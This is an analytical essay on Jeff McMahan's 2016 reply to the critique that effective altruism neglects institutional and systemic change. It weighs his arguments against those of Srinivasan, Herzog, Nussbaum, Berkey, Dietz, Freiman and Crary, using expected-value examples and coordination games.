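# Jeff McMahan on the objection that effective altruism neglects institutional change

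## The 2016 essay and the objection it answers

Effective altruism is the view, and the movement built on it, that people should use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with the resources they give to helping others. Critics complain that it favours direct aid, such as bed nets or cash for poor households, and neglects institutional change, meaning reform of the laws, states, markets and international rules that keep people poor. Berkey (2017) named this complaint the institutional critique in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, though many people call it the systemic change objection. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, still counts it among the most persistent criticisms of the movement. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan answered it in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), a short essay for The Philosophers' Magazine.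 He rejected other philosophers' version of the complaint but took seriously a related one from development economists.

### Effective altruism around 2015

The argument behind the movement goes back to Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". A man who walks past a drowning child to keep mud off his clothes does something abhorrent. Singer asked why we should judge him differently when the child is thousands of miles away and rescue costs as much as a luxury. As Feldman recounts in a review of *Living High and Letting Die*, Singer concluded that affluent people owe very substantial help to the victims of distant disasters and must change their way of life.

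*Living High and Letting Die* (1996), by the philosopher Peter Unger, reached a similar conclusion through a long series of cases. In the central one, the Envelope, someone throws away an appeal from Unicef. Unger argued that we excuse this person, while condemning the man at the pond, only because we reason badly about people who are far away. On his view, a consistent reader would give away most of what she owns. McMahan stresses that both arguments start from judgements most readers already hold, and that neither rests on utilitarianism, the theory that we should always produce the greatest total welfare. Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, sees the movement's origins differently and describes it as an application of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

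By 2015 the movement had its own organisations. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, had started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income. The charity evaluator GiveWell published a yearly list of recommended charities. *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) named four: the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated nets; the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and the Deworm the World Initiative, which fight parasitic worms; and GiveDirectly, which gives out cash. GiveWell estimated that nets and Deworm the World were about ten times as cost-effective as cash. None of the four charities aimed to change a law or a government. The sums have grown considerably since then, and GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026. It still funds the Against Malaria Foundation.

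Critics of effective altruism care about its method of choosing as much as its choices. MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* (2015) tells readers to consider their marginal contribution, which is the difference one more person or dollar makes given what everyone else does. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan describes one of the book's comparisons in her review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015). A doctor who goes to work in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a forty-year career, but if that doctor stayed at home, someone else would probably take the post and save most of them. A financier who gave the Against Malaria Foundation $50,000 a year over the same period would, at MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 a life, save around 580 people who would otherwise have died. Both calculations treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed.

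### McMahan's essay

McMahan was White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford when he wrote the essay. In his book *The Ethics of Killing*, he argues from invented cases, and a reviewer in the London Review of Books knew of no other book that used them so systematically (*Fearful thoughts*).

The essay is about 3,500 words long, or seven pages in the accepted manuscript in Oxford's repository. McMahan begins by complaining that philosophers' commentaries on effective altruism are "often derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument". He finds this dispiriting because, so far as he knows, none of the critics rejects the goal of preventing suffering and early death in the poorest places. Near the end he returns to the mockery and calls it "suggestive of bad faith".

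That is harsh on Srinivasan, at least. The member who opened the Effective Altruism Forum's *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called her review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time, and reported that she had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing it.

McMahan responds to five philosophers. John Gray had reviewed a book by Singer, Srinivasan had reviewed MacAskill, and Nakul Krishna had written a memoir of graduate study at Oxford that was also a critique of the movement. All three draw on Bernard Williams, who objected in the 1970s that utilitarianism gives a person's own projects and attachments no more weight than a stranger's. Much of the essay answers this objection, which has nothing to do with institutions. McMahan discusses Lisa Herzog and Martha Nussbaum in the section on institutional change, which takes up about a page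 and a half of the essay's seven pages. He addresses the economists in one paragraph at the end.

### What Srinivasan and Herzog object to

Srinivasan grants that effective altruists need not oppose radical politics. Since they are committed to whatever does the most good, their view "might for example turn out to support anti-capitalist revolution". But she sees a difficulty in calculating what does the most good.

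MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into electoral politics. He estimated the expected value of her running, which is the good she would do if she succeeded multiplied by the probability of her succeeding. Politically ambitious students on her course had historically had about a one in thirty chance of entering Parliament. Using conservative guesses about the resources an average MP controls, he put the expected value at £8 million, enough to justify choosing politics over her other options. Srinivasan asks what the figure would be for a revolutionary. Anyone who tried to calculate it would have to assign a value and a probability to a world that nobody now would recognise, perhaps one whose people had also changed beyond recognition.

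The best part of Srinivasan's case follows from this. She argues that effective altruists can calculate the effects of small, controlled interventions, but that these leave the deep sources of misery in place, including trade and finance, debt, imperialism, war and the exploitation of labour. When they turn to political problems, the figures become so uncertain that they must rely on the same judgement as everyone else, and their method adds little. Nor can they say that they refuse to put numbers on remote prospects. Srinivasan describes a 2015 conference at Google's headquarters where much of the talk was about human extinction. The reasoning there was that so many people might live in the future that even a minute chance of preventing extinction outweighs helping people alive now. She worries that effective altruists can use such a flexible method to reach whatever conclusions they want.

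McMahan quotes Srinivasan's last paragraph, where the objection becomes more general. She writes that the movement's calculations "presuppose that everyone else will continue to conduct business as usual". She thinks they also assume that the proper object of moral theory is the individual, "not the community, class or state". In her view, a philosopher who assumes this avoids the work of understanding how the world got into its present mess, or of proposing a different one. This claim is as much about what moral philosophy should study as about where money should go. The difficulty of working out what a revolution is worth doesn't directly support it, because a trade union or a political party would face the same difficulty.

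Herzog (2016) begins *Can "Effective Altruism" Really Change The World?* by arguing that effective altruists imagine people as economics textbooks do, as separate individuals who choose the best value from a set of options, except that other people's welfare now counts as part of what they want. She prefers a tradition that runs from Aristotle to Hegel and Marx, in which people inherit social structures that shape their habits and preferences. Herzog thinks people feel powerless to change these structures because they face them alone, and alone they can only pay to repair the worst of the damage. Institutions are "designed and maintained by human beings", and people who act together can remake them. Effective altruists, she says, take the present order as given, "implicitly denying that it can be transformed".

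Herzog asks less of individuals than this may suggest. People already hold positions inside the institutions that need changing, as employees for instance, and can ask whether the practices they take part in fit their moral principles. They can repair the ship they are sailing on "plank by plank by plank". She does not tell anyone to stop donating, but she asks donors to consider whether a cause helps new institutions develop and strengthens people who lack power. Put this way, the objection is that a ranking of charities will always leave out the work people do within their own institutions, because nobody can buy it with a tenth of a salary.

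The weak point in Herzog's objection is the word "denying." She posted an earlier version of the article, *(One of) Effective Altruism's blind spot(s)*, on the blog Justice Everywhere in 2015. A commenter, Tom Parr, pointed out that an effective altruist may believe that institutions can change and still think the money does more good elsewhere, or may pursue the change by voting. Herzog agreed in her replies that effective altruism is in principle compatible with work on systemic change, but said the movement had neglected institutions relative to their importance in real life. The 2016 article still uses the stronger wording.

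### Nussbaum, Unger and a world run by Oxfam

McMahan had encountered the complaint long before the 2016 essay. In September 1997 Nussbaum reviewed Unger's book for the London Review of Books under the title *If Oxfam ran the world*. She found his diagnosis of our confusions about distant strangers "ingenious and cogent". But he concluded that affluent people must give most of their money and property to groups like Oxfam and Unicef, and she took this as a sign that something had gone wrong.

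Nussbaum considered what would happen if everyone Unger addressed followed his advice. Oxfam and Unicef would become enormously rich, while other charities would decline and many universities would close. With so much property given away, governments could no longer pay for their welfare programmes and would increasingly hand their work to the two charities, whose officers have no training for it and answer to no electorate. Nussbaum wrote that India's government is inefficient and prone to corruption but is accountable to Indians. She also cited the economist Amartya Sen, who had shown that freedom of speech and of the press does much to avert famine. A world governed by unelected agencies might lose that protection, in which case Unger's advice would cause the hunger it was meant to relieve.

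Nussbaum then listed seven questions that a useful account of human misery should address. The first was what a good theory of global political justice would look like. She wrote that Unger offered no help with this question because he "is basically not interested in institutional and political issues".

A reply appeared in the London Review of Books on 2 October under Unger's name. McMahan revealed in the 2016 essay that he had co-written it, mainly because Unger "did not trust his ability to write a temperate response". In it, they called Nussbaum's account a bewildering misreading. Unger had addressed his injunction to "the individual reader in the world as it is", a world in which Oxfam America, US for Unicef and Care together received less from private donors than Harvard did. His advice concerned what that reader should do on the assumption that most affluent people would go on giving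 little or nothing and that no radical institutional change was coming in the foreseeable future.

The two men also conceded that co-ordinated action at the institutional level would doubtless be "vastly more efficient", and that perhaps the world would one day be ready for it. When McMahan quoted this sentence of the letter in 2016, he started after the concession, although he did not retract it in the essay. He also scolded critics who pause to reveal how much they have given, which is awkward given Unger's remark in the letter that he and Nussbaum may be the two American philosophers who most strongly support Oxfam America.

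Singer joined the exchange a fortnight later. In his letter, he compared Nussbaum's argument to saying that nobody should work late to avoid the rush hour, because if everyone did, the rush hour would come later. Singer and Unger had the stronger argument here. Advice meant for a world in which few people give cannot be refuted by imagining that everybody gives, since it no longer applies in that world. In her rejoinder of 30 October, Nussbaum repeated that Unger's recommendation would be disastrous if followed, but she did not address the condition he had attached to it.

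She did restate a complaint that doesn't depend on the thought experiment: Unger's "total failure to confront institutional and political issues". Even a lone donor in an ungenerous world needs to know how a charity's work affects the government of the country where it operates, which the letter doesn't address.

### The wrong agent, or damage to states

Nussbaum's review contained two objections, which later critics have often treated as one. The first is that Unger and the effective altruists after him reason about the wrong agent, because they ask what an individual should do about poverty when only communities, classes or states could end it. In a single sentence late in the review, Nussbaum made the second objection, that any real solution needs economic planning and the proper use of markets, and that direct giving that undermines these will probably make things worse.

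Srinivasan and Herzog make the charge about agents, while the political scientist Emily Clough and the economist Angus Deaton make the one about damage. Clough and Deaton worry about displacement, in which a state's own services shrink or weaken because outsiders, often non-governmental organisations (NGOs), provide them instead. The two charges are easy to confuse, partly because the critics borrow from one another. Herzog cites Deaton when she calls for changes to capitalism. Berkey lists Srinivasan and Herzog as proponents of the institutional critique, along with Clough, Deaton and another economist, Daron Acemoglu, whom McMahan never mentions.

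The charges need different answers, however. Someone could agree that bed nets save lives and harm no government, and still hold that moral theory should begin with the state. No field trial would settle that dispute. The charge about damage is a matter of evidence, and it has force even if the individual is the right agent to reason about. If a charity weakens a health ministry, a donor who counted only the lives it saved has miscalculated by effective altruism's own standard. McMahan judged the charges differently. He wrote that nothing in the philosophers' writings had led him to change his view of effective altruism, but that he found certain criticisms from economists "quite forceful".

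## McMahan's reply to the philosophers: what one person should do when institutions fail

In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan makes five points in reply to Srinivasan, Herzog and Nussbaum. First, an individual has to take other people's conduct as it is. Second, an individual is not a state, and political work may be less likely to help anyone than direct aid. Third, it is still better if some people do political work while others give direct aid. Fourth, a critic who accepts only reform resembles someone who blames a doctor for treating the wounded. Fifth, people who hear that poverty is a job for states may do nothing about it themselves. McMahan offers no evidence for these points, though the second and fifth depend on it.

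### Acting alone

Srinivasan complained that effective altruists assume everyone else will carry on as usual. McMahan agrees that they do, but this seems to him "exactly right", because each of us has to choose "against the background of what others will in fact do".

That is hard to deny, but some of what others will do depends on the person deciding. An organiser who knocks on doors changes how many people turn up to a meeting. McMahan's principle applies to her too, as long as she counts the people she will persuade. It doesn't justify treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed, as MacAskill did when he compared the doctor with the financier. Collins (2019) goes further and argues that individuals have a duty to signal their willingness to coordinate, so that together they can do more good than they would by acting separately.

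In the second step, McMahan turns to the claim that communities, classes and states are the proper agents. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, and he can determine only what he himself will do. He could work on changing his state's institutions, or even those of the world economy. But the probability that he would make a difference to badly off people "may be substantially lower" that way than if he helped them directly.

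McMahan does not estimate this probability, and a lower probability does not settle the choice, because the size of the benefit also matters. Suppose a donor can either make a gift that is certain to save one life or give the same money to a campaign for a reform that would save 10,000 lives. Her money matters to the campaign only if it would have failed without her. If the chance of that is 1 in 20,000, her contribution is worth 10,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.5 expected lives, and she should make the gift. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, her contribution is worth 2 expected lives, and the campaign is twice as good as the gift. The two options are equal at 1 in 10,000. McMahan's remark about probability is true in both cases, since contributing to the campaign is thousands of times less likely than the gift to save anyone, but the gift is the better option only in the first.

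People who estimate such chances disagree by much more than a factor of four. *Casting the decisive vote*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares estimates of the chance that a single vote decides an election with n voters. In one simplified model, the chance is roughly 1 in the square root of n, or 1 in 10,000 if a hundred million people vote. In another, it is something like 1 in 10^2659 for an American presidential election. The post uses 1 in n as a benchmark because the total benefit of a good result also grows with n, so a chance of about 1 in n gives the community enough expected benefit to justify voting. Elections happen often and leave good records, but nobody has comparable records for reforms of world trade. McMahan was therefore right to write "may be", but he has shown only that direct aid may be the better choice.

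### The doctor and the division of labour

McMahan thinks it "obviously better" if people both give direct aid and seek institutional change. He calls for "a certain division of moral labor", with some people helping the poorest directly and others working through politics to change institutions. Likewise, he thinks that although some philosophers study what individuals owe when institutions malfunction, this does not excuse philosophers from trying to understand global justice.

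McMahan does not explain how people should divide themselves between direct aid and political work. If everyone compares the two as he does, and political work looks worse to each of them, nobody will do it. Diminishing returns would sometimes prevent this. Once donors had paid for nets in the places with the most malaria, the next gift would save fewer lives and political work would look better by comparison. But when a campaign needs a minimum number of supporters, joining it achieves least when few others have joined. People who each make the best choice available to them could therefore leave it without support indefinitely, even if they all wanted it to succeed.

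McMahan imagines a critic who thinks that reforming global economic institutions is "the only acceptable option" and that giving to the poor is self-indulgent. He compares this critic to someone who condemns a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of working to remove its causes.

The analogy succeeds against that critic, and others have added to it. Freiman points out that the critic's principle would forbid us to release a wrongly convicted prisoner, since his release does nothing about the causes of wrongful conviction, and would also rule out free school lunches. He quotes the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it would be "grotesque" to refuse money to poor people because one deplores the system that made them poor. Berkey adds that global reforms are slow, especially when powerful people resist them, and that many people whom direct aid would help today would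 never benefit from them. A doctor who left the ward to campaign for peace would likewise give up his present patients for the sake of later ones. Berkey leaves open whether such a choice could be justified, but he denies that respect for today's poor could require it.

It is less clear that anyone holds the view McMahan attacks. As far as Freiman can tell, nobody does. Berkey disagrees, and told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's podcast and magazine, that many critics seem to want to suggest that all our efforts should go towards root causes. The likeliest candidate is the philosopher Brian Leiter, whom Freiman quotes asking what would happen if people with resources "committed all of it" to radical political and economic reform. But Leiter was asking what Singer's followers could achieve if they all did this, not claiming that a single donor does wrong by paying for bed nets.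 Herzog does not tell anyone to stop donating either.

The doctor analogy does not undermine a more moderate critic's view that some of a person's effort must go to reform. We could reasonably expect a war doctor to vote against the war, or to testify about what he had seen, without asking him to abandon his patients. The doctor's skill is also much more valuable in a hospital than at a peace conference, whereas a donor's money can pay for a lobbyist as easily as for a bed net. McMahan assumes, too, that treating the wounded does not prolong the war, and the economists dispute the equivalent assumption about aid.

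In the last step, McMahan predicts how the critics' message will affect people who are not philosophers. If they come to believe that communities, classes and states are the appropriate agents, he thinks they will probably be "quite content to leave the problems to those entities". Researchers could test this by giving people the argument and recording their later donations and political work, but McMahan cites no such study. He also does not consider the opposite prediction, which the philosopher Paul Gomberg had already made in 2002 when he complained that private giving "promotes political quietism".

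In a conversation with Knowledge at Wharton, Berkey said he finds it hard to understand a person who would vote for a large increase in her own taxes to help the poor but would not give the same money voluntarily. If people who are willing to do one are usually willing to do the other, readers whom Srinivasan wins over to politics may also become more generous donors. If McMahan is right that telling people states are the proper agents makes them passive, that would be a reason to take care over how one says it, but it would not make the claim false.

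### A canoe, a pain machine and two donors

McMahan says little about collective obligations, which are duties that belong to a group and that no member can fulfil alone. A critic could argue that affluent people have such a duty to reform institutions, and that each of them must therefore do her part. Berkey tests this argument with a case he calls Drowning Children. Three rescuers could save five drowning children with a canoe, but only if all three get in. One rescuer could instead save two of the children with life preservers. If she knows the others will not get into the canoe, she should clearly use the life preservers. If she sat in the canoe, she would be doing her share of the group's duty, but all five children would drown.

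Berkey offers the case only as a counterexample to the idea that, whatever the rest of the group will do, people generally have stronger reasons to do their part in a collective obligation than to help in other ways. He does not claim that global poverty resembles drowning in every morally relevant respect.

Politics often allows partial success, unlike the canoe case. Berkey observes that people who campaign for a fully just policy may end up with one that is only an improvement. In a second case he describes, a machine causes a person called D perceptibly more pain for each switch that is on, so one person can reduce D's pain even if the others do nothing. The invented campaign above either saved 10,000 lives or saved none. If it would probably save a few hundred even when it fell short, it would be a much better prospect than it appeared from the earlier figures. The donor would still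 have to compare what her share achieves with what the gift achieves, which is how McMahan thinks she should decide.

Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, describes two people who both decide in this way and together do badly. Each can give to GiveDirectly or to a group that campaigns to lift restrictions on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign lifts millions out of poverty if both donors support it, and fails otherwise.

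| | Second donor gives to GiveDirectly | Second donor gives to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **First donor gives to GiveDirectly** | Two people leave poverty | One person leaves poverty |
| **First donor gives to the campaign** | One person leaves poverty | Millions leave poverty |

Suppose both give to GiveDirectly. Neither could have done more good by switching, because a gift to the campaign from only one of them achieves nothing. Each has decided given what the other in fact did, as McMahan asks, and millions of people stay poor. Dietz takes the structure of this case from Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan, who had used it to challenge act-utilitarianism, the form of utilitarianism that judges each act separately.

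Dietz concludes that the two donors have a collective obligation to fund the campaign, but he does not say that either should fund it alone. He relies on Regan's result that whenever a group achieves the best outcome it can, each member has also done the best she could given what the others did. If one member could have done better, the group could have too. So effective altruists can accept the collective obligation without giving up anything they believe about individuals. Dietz considers effective altruism "incomplete" but not mistaken.

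Some philosophers, including Holly Lawford-Smith, think that only organised groups can have obligations. Dietz replies that effective altruist organisations meet this standard, and that the whole movement may meet a looser one. He is less confident that the movement faces a real choice like the one in his example, and calls this "a difficult empirical question". When he wrote, members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million. They might have spent it opposing Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016, but Hillary Clinton outspent Trump by about $370 million and still lost. Dietz expects the problem to matter more as the movement grows. Effective altruists look for neglected causes, and large political campaigns usually attract plenty of attention.

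Dietz also has to explain how a group's obligation could change what any member does. His answer is team reasoning, in which a person chooses an action because it is her part in the best group plan, even if she does not think the action ideal in itself. Dietz allows team reasoners to be "circumspect" and do their part only when they expect others to do theirs. They would therefore not end up alone in the canoe in Berkey's example. But two donors who each expect the other to choose GiveDirectly will also go on choosing it.

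Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, gave two answers. The first is that Dietz has misread the critics, who appear to think their arguments give reasons to reject effective altruists' account of what individuals should do. Berkey is probably right, since Srinivasan and Herzog do not write as if they were extending a theory they otherwise accept. But even if Dietz misread the critics, the argument can still be good, because the two donors still leave millions in poverty.

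Berkey's other answer is that effective altruism is a social movement, so lacking a theory of collective obligation does not make it objectionably incomplete. He notes that Regan and Robert Goodin have each proposed views that require individuals to stand ready to cooperate but do not rely on duties that belong to groups. A movement could ask its members to pool resources on that basis and leave the theory to philosophers. This is a fair reply about theory, but in practice Berkey concedes most of what Dietz wanted, since members who stand ready to cooperate would ask what they could achieve together.

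Collins's view is closer to the one Berkey finds in the critics. She argues that powerful and wealthy states have duties, that their citizens inherit duties as members, and that these may leave little room for duties that people work out individually. Citizens might, for example, have to help right their state's past wrongs, but it would not follow that they must do political work. Berkey (2024) argues that effective altruist giving is often among the best ways for well-off people to meet their obligations as beneficiaries of global injustice.

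### Lifeguards and fence builders

Freiman argues against the moderate critic, whom McMahan's doctor example did not address. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in an enormous lake while the community organises people to build a fence around it. A volunteer can be a lifeguard and save several children, or she can help with the fence. Her work on the fence will make no difference, either because there are enough builders without her or because there are too few even with her. Freiman concludes that she should spend all her volunteering time as a lifeguard, and that it would be wrong to spend even part of it on the fence. He thinks most people are in the same position when it comes to political change. In another case, Harriett is a heart surgeon who operates without pay, and a patient would die if she took time off to study the candidates and vote.

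Freiman discusses only the duty to help others and sets aside other possible reasons for political work, such as a duty to avoid complicity in injustice. Within those limits he is right about his lake, but he settles the important question by assuming that one more volunteer has no chance of being decisive. A real volunteer seldom knows that the fence has too many builders or hopelessly few. She knows there is some chance it will need exactly one more. In the invented example above, a donor with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being decisive would almost certainly make no difference to the campaign, but her contribution would still be worth twice as much as a life saved for certain.

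Freiman does not apply the same standard to charity. He treats $5,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation as a life saved, yet most of the nets it buys save nobody. The figure is an average over many nets, and a small chance of deciding a political outcome should be treated the same way. That chance may still be worth very little. Freiman may be right that the chance of tipping an anti-capitalist revolution is negligible, and he grants in a footnote that a person near a tipping point could have good reason to join. But the claim that a chance is worth little has to be argued for each cause, with some estimate of both the chance and the stakes.

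In his reply to Dietz, Freiman does count the chance that one person's contribution will be decisive. He proposes a dominant assurance contract, a device he takes from the economist Alexander Tabarrok, which doesn't require donors to become team reasoners. Donors each pledge $5,000 to the immigration campaign, which receives the money only if pledges reach $10 million, the amount Freiman stipulates is enough to win the reform. If pledges fall short, each donor gets her $5,000 back with a $200 bonus. A donor who expects failure should pledge because she will then have $5,200 to give to GiveDirectly. As the total approaches $10 million, she should pledge because of "the increasingly high chance" that her pledge will bring it to that amount.

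The contract would solve the problem of the two donors, whose gifts are both needed, but it is less reliable with thousands of donors. At $5,000 each, the campaign needs 2,000 pledges. If it stopped at 1,999, the organiser would owe almost $400,000 in bonuses, and someone has to put up that money beforehand. Freiman also leaves out the donor who expects the fund to pass $10 million without her. His reasoning about the lake implies that she should give her $5,000 to GiveDirectly instead, and if enough people think as she does, the fund will fail. The contract also requires knowing how much money success would take, and Clinton's defeat suggests that this is rarely known in political campaigns.

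Freiman says that if leaders of effective altruist organisations could do more good by arranging such contracts and didn't, they would have failed to meet their individual obligations. Dietz could accept most of this. He and Freiman disagree about whether the group has an obligation of its own, but they agree that someone should be working out what donors could achieve together.

Freiman's view only partly fits McMahan's division of labour. In the blog post *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, Freiman writes that most people should move the time and energy they spend on politics to more effective private altruism. This leaves room for specialists, and he approves of organisations such as the Institute for Progress, which works on policy. If enough people are already building the fence, his advice is only about which job the next volunteer should take. One worry is that nobody would build it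 if everyone reasoned as he does. Freiman replies that we would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon, which is no objection to becoming one. But when farmers are scarce, food prices rise and people go back to farming. Nothing similar draws volunteers to a half-built fence, and on Freiman's own account, people have less reason to join when there are fewer builders.

McMahan and Freiman also differ over the ordinary person who gives some money and does some political work. McMahan does not object to her in his essay. Freiman thinks she does wrong whenever her political work makes no difference, because she could have used that time to help someone. Berkey, who defends effective altruism against the same critics, told Knowledge at Wharton that giving and political work are both valuable and that morality might even require both.

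## Whether openness to reform in principle is enough

McMahan allows that a person may choose political work, and he thinks it good that some people do. Singer and Berkey claim that effective altruists would turn to politics if it did more good than direct aid, which McMahan does not claim. If they are right, a critic who proves that reform works better has given effective altruists useful advice, not an objection to effective altruism.

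### Adopting whatever works

In 2015 the Boston Review published a forum in which Acemoglu, Deaton and others responded to an essay by Singer. Several of them expected effective altruists to neglect the large political and economic reforms that would treat the causes of poverty. In his reply, Singer conceded that nobody can test such reforms in randomized trials, but argued that effective altruists can estimate a reform's chance of success and will work for it if its expected value is higher than that of a smaller intervention. Evidence that another strategy does more good cannot refute effective altruism, he wrote, "because effective altruists will then adopt that strategy". He added that sometimes treating the symptoms of poverty is the best we can do, because we do not know the root causes or cannot change them.

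Berkey developed this reply into an argument. On his account, effective altruists believe that well-off people have strong reasons to devote significant resources to important moral problems, and that improving people's welfare or quality of life is a source of such reasons. They also think people have strong reasons to prefer efforts that do more good, and should use the best available evidence to identify them. Charity is not part of any of these commitments. The institutional critique would count against effective altruism itself only if it were plausible and conflicted with at least one of these commitments, and Berkey argues that no version of it meets both conditions.

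If the evidence favours reform, effective altruists' commitments give them reason to pursue it, and Berkey accepts that they may turn out to be obligated to devote most of their time and money to it. The critic's view conflicts with these commitments only if she wants people to pursue reform even when the evidence suggests that something else would do more good. To defend that view, she could deny that relieving hardship gives us strong reasons to act, or hold that the reasons for reform outweigh other reasons even when reform has almost no chance of succeeding. Berkey finds both positions implausible. The second requires the critic to deny that our reasons to join an effort weaken as it becomes less likely to succeed.

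He adds that effective altruists already accept a low chance of success when they fund work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival. To be consistent, they should be equally open to reforms with a small chance of an enormous benefit. But Berkey suspects that many critics consider the work on existential risk misguided, and he sees no clear principle by which they could rank the unlikely reforms they favor above it.

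His argument leaves open what counts as good. In the Boston Review forum, Gabriel quoted GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky as saying of justice and liberty as ends in themselves that "those aren't things we're interested in". Someone who thinks this way will value the repeal of an unjust law only for its effects on welfare. Singer replied that effective altruists have no party line on justice, and the commitments Berkey lists do not exclude it. But effective altruists may still ignore justice when they compare charities, even if they are free to consider it.

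### The slippery utilitarian

Soon after Singer's reply appeared, the blogger Ben Kuhn objected to it in *The Slippery Utilitarian*. He agreed that evidence for a better strategy cannot refute the claim that people should improve the world as effectively as they can. But effective altruism is also a group of people who try to work out what that claim implies and can get it wrong. The critics were saying that effective altruists had overlooked promising strategies. To answer them, Kuhn wrote, a defender must either explain why those strategies are not the best ones or admit that the movement has gone wrong.

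This seems right. An investor who resolves to buy whichever shares will rise the most has an excellent principle and may still lose money every year. In his reply, Singer defends the principle of effective altruism but does not examine how well effective altruists have applied it.

Berkey can accept most of this, because he defends effective altruism's core commitments and not every choice effective altruists make in applying them. He concedes that much of the movement's public outreach tends to suggest a narrower view than his own. Crary cites him among the defenders who allow that effective altruists have sometimes relied too heavily on the kind of evidence randomized trials supply. On Berkey's account, institutional critics may still identify mistakes in how effective altruism is applied. This leaves open whether effective altruists, using their current methods, would detect a valuable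 reform if one were available.

### Benefits that arrive all at once

Effective altruists commonly assume diminishing returns, which is sensible for bed nets, but a simple game from the philosophical literature on effective altruism shows how the assumption can mislead. Two people each choose between direct aid and reform. The table gives the total good they do in two versions of the game, the first where they achieve nothing if they choose differently and the second where they achieve 0.6.

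| | Split achieves 0 | Split achieves 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose direct aid** | 1 | 1 |
| **One switches to reform** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Both switch to reform** | 2 | 2 |
| **Forecast for both switching, assuming diminishing returns** | −1 at best | 0.2 at best |

The forecast is based on watching one person switch. In the original game, that switch loses 1 unit of good and the next gains 2, but anyone who assumes diminishing returns would expect the next to lose at least 1. If a split produces 0.6 units, the first switch loses only 0.4, but the forecast is still far below the true result.

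Expected value reasoning avoids this error. In the original game, each person should choose reform if the other has more than a 1 in 3 chance of doing so. If a split achieves 0.6, a chance above 2 in 9 is enough. Dietz's two donors faced a similar choice, but the problem here is how someone gathers evidence. Both players could accept everything on Berkey's list and still never consider reform, because the small trial they would naturally run makes reform look counterproductive.

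Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, find a similar fault in how charity evaluators work. They sympathise with the movement and agree that its principles allow for systemic change, but they criticise a rule of thumb they call myopic marginalism. An evaluator who follows it divides a programme's past benefits by its past costs, or compares the latest rise in benefits with the latest rise in costs, and predicts that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last. The prediction holds only if benefits grow smoothly with spending.

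Côté and Steuwer's main example is female genital mutilation. In some communities men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, and women have few prospects outside marriage, so a family that refuses alone harms its daughter's chances. Once enough families refuse, the disadvantage disappears and everyone else has reason to stop. They cite research by Gerry Mackie on footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation after a large enough minority gave it up. A campaign against such a practice may achieve nothing measurable, or even leave the families it persuades worse off, until enough families have joined and all the benefit comes at once. An evaluator who measures the campaign before then will record a failure, however much good it would do on a larger scale.

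Economists can divide the credit in such cases using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could have formed. If lifting a rock takes two farmers, the one who arrives second adds the whole result, so averaging over both orders gives each of them half the credit. An evaluator can calculate this only if she knows that lifting the rock takes two people. Côté and Steuwer argue that nobody knows the equivalent number for a social norm, and that past cases are too few and too different to supply it. Pooling donations, an idea one might draw from Dietz's argument, does not help donors who cannot tell how much would be enough. A water treatment plant also does no good until it is fully paid for, but it is an easier case because engineers can say what it will cost.

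An evaluator can do a little better than rely on past returns. Suppose a practice will collapse once a certain number of families refuse it, and that number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. The first family to refuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the practice. If 500 families have refused without ending it, the next has a 1 in 500 chance, so persuading that family is worth twice as much, even though past returns show only failures. The equal odds are a guess, and a long run of failures may also mean that the practice has no tipping point. Still, even a rough guess takes account of the chance that the next refusal will end the practice, which past returns don't show.

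GiveWell avoids such bets for a different reason. It has written that it generally prefers strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more. Côté and Steuwer accept that a reasonable donor may share this preference, but they deny that every reasonable donor must. They also point out that if all effective altruists avoid such bets, money will consistently go to health and income, which evaluators can measure, at the expense of liberty and justice. They conclude that a donor may permissibly choose either GiveWell's charities or a group such as Girls Not Brides, which campaigns against child marriage.

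That conclusion is too permissive. Côté and Steuwer cite research finding that as many as three-quarters of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit, and there is little reason to expect political campaigns to do better on average. Côté and Steuwer themselves say that donors can look for organisations that are transparent, set plausible goals and usually meet them. A donor who does this may reasonably decide that one campaign is a better bet than bed nets and another is a worse one. Their argument does show, however, that an evaluator cannot treat a missing estimate as a low one.

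### Crary on why better methods would not help

Crary thinks the problem is more basic than method. She quotes McMahan's claim that effective altruism is "independent of any theoretical commitments" and calls it false. She counts him, with Berkey, among those who treat the institutional critique as a request to apply effective altruism more faithfully. She grants that effective altruists can add collective action to the options they assess and find new ways to measure its effects, but she objects that they try to make these assessments from no particular point of view.

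On Crary's account, values are part of the social world, and only someone with the right sensitivity can recognise them. To see that a factory exploits its workers, for example, we need to understand what people owe one another as well as what the workers earn. Acting rightly can mean promoting other people's welfare or giving them what they are due. When justice calls for giving people their due, she argues, it is a mistake to call the outcome morally worse because welfare was lower. If so, effective altruists have no single scale on which to find the "most good". Their preference for small, measurable interventions is then "not a fixable methodological flaw", because their picture of morality looks plausible only in those cases.

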